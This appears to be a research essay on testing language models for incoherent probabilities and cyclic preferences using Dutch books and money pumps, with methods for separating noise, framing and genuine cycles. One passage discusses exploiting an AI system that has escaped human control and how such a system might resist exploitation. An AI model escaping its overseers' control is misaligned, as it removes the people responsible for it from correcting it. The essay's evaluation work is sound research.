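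In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that incoherence follows from how language models work, so no amount of training can remove it. A next-word predictor chooses or samples the words most likely to follow the prompt, and Goldstein thinks this process can't reliably imitate an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected value.

His argument assumes that the model's token probabilities are *semantically coherent*, meaning that they depend on how likely the model takes the claims themselves to be. The probability of "yes" to a question should equal the probability of "no" to its negation. It also assumes that the model is uncertain about which answer is correct. Suppose that A and B can't both happen and that the model divides its probability among three hypotheses:

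| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

At temperature zero, the model outputs 30% for A and 40% for B, the probabilities under the first hypothesis. For "A or B" it outputs 30%, because the other two hypotheses both give that answer and have more combined weight than the first. A bookie can sell the model a $100 bet on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and buy a $100 bet on "A or B" from it for $30. The payouts cancel in every case, so the model loses $40.

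The argument about preferences has the same form. The model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C and 0.2 each to the rankings B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. It chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, because rankings with 60% of the total weight support each choice. This is Condorcet's pattern with different weights.

These examples are valid, but they don't show that cycles are inevitable. Suppose the weights are 35% for A, B, C, 20% for B, A, C, 20% for B, C, A and 25% for C, B, A. The model is just as uncertain, since no ranking has even half the weight. But at temperature zero it chooses B over A, B over C and A over C, which is transitive. Goldstein's conclusion depends on how the rankings disagree as well as how much. The high transitivity scores that Buchanan and Foster found after correcting for position are also hard to reconcile with a guarantee of cycles.

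The assumption of uncertainty is doubtful too. Goldstein notes that a person with the same three hypotheses would average them and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which is coherent. A model could do the same internally and then put nearly all its probability on the answer "46%". Goldstein replies that training discourages such certainty, because models learn from varied text and developers penalise extreme predictions.

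Andrews and Sarkar asked gpt-oss-120b each question five times at temperature 1, and for 95% of the questions it gave the same answer every time. There was little uncertainty about which number it would give, but its numbers were still incoherent, which suggests that the incoherence didn't come mainly from the mechanism Goldstein describes. It more likely arose because the model works out each probability separately. An earlier paper, *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024), attributes ChatGPT's exposure to Dutch books to a failure to recognise that two sentences meant the same thing. That failure violates semantic coherence, which Goldstein assumes.

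Goldstein allows an exception for a single conversation. If the model can see that it gave A 30% and B 40%, it can answer 70% for "A or B". He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, which may be incoherent, from the agent of the context, which need not be. The near-zero profit when gpt-oss-120b saw all 14 events together fits this distinction. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) makes the same distinction, testing for Dutch books both across separate chats and within one. In related tests of how models update their beliefs on new evidence, the models generally broke the rules of probability, but reasoning and the ability to run code drastically improved their results.

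The exception weakens Goldstein's suggestion that people could use money pumps to take resources from an AI system that had escaped their control. He says the pump would work even if the system knew it was exploitable. But a system that can read its own trading history can answer "no", and next-word prediction doesn't make "no" an unlikely answer after a long list of losing trades.

Goldstein's argument is stronger when the model samples its answers, because a trader can then profit from two rankings that disagree about just one pair of options. But a trader can also profit from ordinary noise around a single ranking.

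### What noise alone pays

Suppose a model has one fixed ranking of two laptops, with a utility gap of 1 between them, and its choices contain logistic noise with a scale of 1. A trader always offers the laptop the model doesn't hold, for a fee worth 0.1. When the offer is an upgrade, the model gains 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and accepts with probability

1/(1 + e^(−0.9)) = 0.711.

When it is a downgrade, the model loses 1.1 and accepts with probability 1/(1 + e^(1.1)) = 0.250.

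On average, the trader waits 1/0.711 = 1.41 offers for the upgrade and 1/0.250 = 4.00 offers for the downgrade. A round trip therefore takes 5.41 offers and earns two fees, or about 0.37 fees per offer. The same calculation gives a scale for other choosers:

| Chooser | Fees per offer in the long run |
|---|---|
| One ranking, no noise | 0 |
| One ranking, gap of 1, with noise | 0.37 |
| No preference, with noise | 0.48 |
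| Cycle of three, each gap 1, with noise | 0.71 |
| Strict cycle, no noise | 1 |

Paying 0.37 fees per offer is not evidence of cyclic preferences. Noise in a model's choices raises the pump's income if the model has a consistent ranking and lowers it if the preferences are cyclic, so the two cases become harder to tell apart as noise grows. A model with no preferences pays more than one with a clear ranking because it has no reason to refuse downgrades.

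The baseline also depends on the order of the trades. Suppose the model has a fixed ranking of three laptops, A, B and C from best to worst, with a gap of 1 between neighbours. A trader who offers swaps from C to B to A and back to C earns 0.25 fees per offer, because the model rarely accepts the large downgrade from A to C. The trader earns 0.33 in the opposite direction. The simulated model therefore has to receive the same offers in the same order as the real one.

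Charging a small fee shows how often the model can be induced to trade but understates how much a trader could take from it. With two laptops, the trader in this example would do best to charge about 1.2 units of utility. The model would then pay only 0.16 fees per offer, but the trader's income per offer would rise from 0.04 to 0.20. The number of fees per offer therefore means little unless the size of the fee is also reported.

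### Separating noise, frames and cycles

An experimenter can use the total money pump to divide a score into parts. The experimenter fixes the model's role and a list of price sets, and states what happens to unspent money. The model then sees every set of prices in several wordings and with the options in both orders, and answers each prompt many times in separate sessions. Each combination of wording and order is a frame. The experimenter must use every frame equally often at every set of prices.

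The experimenter then computes the total money pump per question three times:

1. On the draws, where each answer counts as its own purchase.
2. On frame averages, where the data are the choice probabilities for each set of prices in each frame.
3. On overall averages, where the data are the choice probabilities for each set of prices after averaging over the frames.

In the long run, the score cannot rise from one step to the next, because an arbitrageur who can profit from averaged purchases can make the same profit from the individual ones by moving the corresponding share of each kind of purchase. Sampling noise accounts for the drop from the first score to the second, and frames account for the drop from the second to the third.

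The following examples give long-run scores in dollars per question. The first four use the item worth $1 at prices of $0.50 and $1.50. In the last example, the model buys coffee at the prices from the three-trip example. It picks the brand that completes the cycle 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

| Model | Draws | Frame averages | Overall averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
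| Noise, wording shifts the score by 0.6 either way | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Noise, wording shifts the score by 2 either way | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0 |
| No noise, wording shifts the score by 0.6 either way | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coffee cycle with random errors | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first three models have almost the same score on draws, but the third model's inconsistency comes mostly from the wording, and the fourth's comes entirely from it. Only the coffee buyer is still inconsistent after both rounds of averaging.

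Averaging over frames works because a wording that appears equally often at every price acts like noise that doesn't depend on the price. If a wording had a stronger effect at high prices, some of that effect could remain in the third score. A change in the scale of the noise or in the value of a dollar could also affect the score. A positive third score therefore rules out a single stable utility function with noise and frame effects that don't depend on price, but further tests are needed to show whether the cause is a cycle.

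A mixture of rankings is harder to detect with this method. If the model draws its rankings with the same probabilities at every price, the third score is zero and the mixture appears as noise in the first drop. Condorcet's mixture can pass the test on averages and still produce a cycle by majority, so anyone who plans to use majority votes should also compute the score on the majority answers.

Software already exists for part of this. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* describes asking a model to choose from each menu 20 times and testing whether the choice frequencies fit a stable distribution of preferences. It also reports that a third option reversed a choice between two others 15 times in a hiring task and twice in an alert task. These counts are hard to compare unless both tasks offered the same number of chances for a reversal.

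### What small samples do to each part

Too few questions make the score on draws too low, because the arbitrageur has no matching purchase for some refusals. The scores on averages come out too high when the sample is small. Suppose a model ignores prices and buys half the time at both $0.50 and $1.50. Its true score on overall averages is zero. With 20 draws at each price, chance differences between the two purchase rates give it an expected score of about 3 cents per question, which falls to about 1.6 cents with 80 draws.

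Frame averages have more sampling error than overall averages because each uses fewer answers. With four wordings, two orders and ten repeats, each overall average uses 80 answers and each frame average uses ten. If the true probability is 60%, the standard errors are about 5 and 15 percentage points. The method will therefore usually overstate the frame part and understate the noise part. With only one answer per prompt, each frame average is a single answer, so the first two scores are identical and the method counts all the noise as a frame effect.

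A simulation can correct for this. The experimenter fits a model with one value for each option, one noise scale, and one constant shift for each option in each frame. The experimenter uses it to generate, say, 1,000 artificial datasets with the same prices, frames and number of repeats, and computes all three scores for each. If the real third score is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, a single ranking with noise and constant frame effects is a poor explanation of the choices. To test for frame effects, the experimenter refits the model without the shifts, simulates again, and compares the real drop from the second score to the third with the simulated drops.

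It is safer not to assume logistic noise in this simulation, and Chawla and colleagues did not assume it in theirs. The wrong noise could distort the estimate of sampling error and lead to a false report of a cycle.

As a second check, the experimenter can split the answers in half, find the most profitable reshuffle of the averages in one half, and calculate what it would earn in the other. This keeps luck in the first half from counting as profit. The resulting estimate tends to be too low, because the chosen reshuffle may not be the best one, while the ordinary estimate tends to be too high. If both halves are reasonably large, the true value probably lies between the two estimates.

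### What to report

A score is hard to interpret without the exact model version, the date, the sampling settings, including temperature, and whether the model reasoned before it answered. The report should also include the role, all the wordings, and what the prompt told the model about unspent money. It should give the number of refusals and unusable answers beside the score. Andrews and Sarkar repeated queries until they got a valid answer, and reported the number of retries.

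Results from a computed pump are clearest in dollars per question and as a share of spending, given separately for draws, frame averages and overall averages. A report on a live pump should state the fees per offer for both the model and a simulated chooser with one noisy ranking, the size of the fee, and whether the model could see its earlier trades. Live and computed results should be in separate columns, because a refusal lowers only the live result.

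Confidence intervals should reflect the choice of questions as well as the randomness of the answers. A thousand answers about one pair of laptops are very weak evidence about other laptops. Andrews and Sarkar calculated their intervals by drawing whole dates at random, which kept related questions together. An experimenter testing preferences could do the same with groups of products.

A low score should also come with evidence that the test could have found a problem. Researchers can simulate a chooser with a known cycle, such as one that follows the coffee cycle 60% of the time, and report how often the test detects it. If the test detects the cycle in only a third of the simulations, a low score is weak evidence that the model has no such cycle.

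The score also depends on which items the experimenter includes. Andrews and Sarkar point out that their score can never fall when they add events, and the total money pump in dollars can never fall when an experimenter adds purchases. Dividing by the number of questions removes the effect of size, but a list of items close in value will still leave more room for reversals than a list of items far apart in value. The experimenter should fix the list before testing, report separate scores for close and distant options, and recompute the result with each item left out. If dropping a single laptop removes most of the score, the problem may lie in how the prompt describes that laptop.
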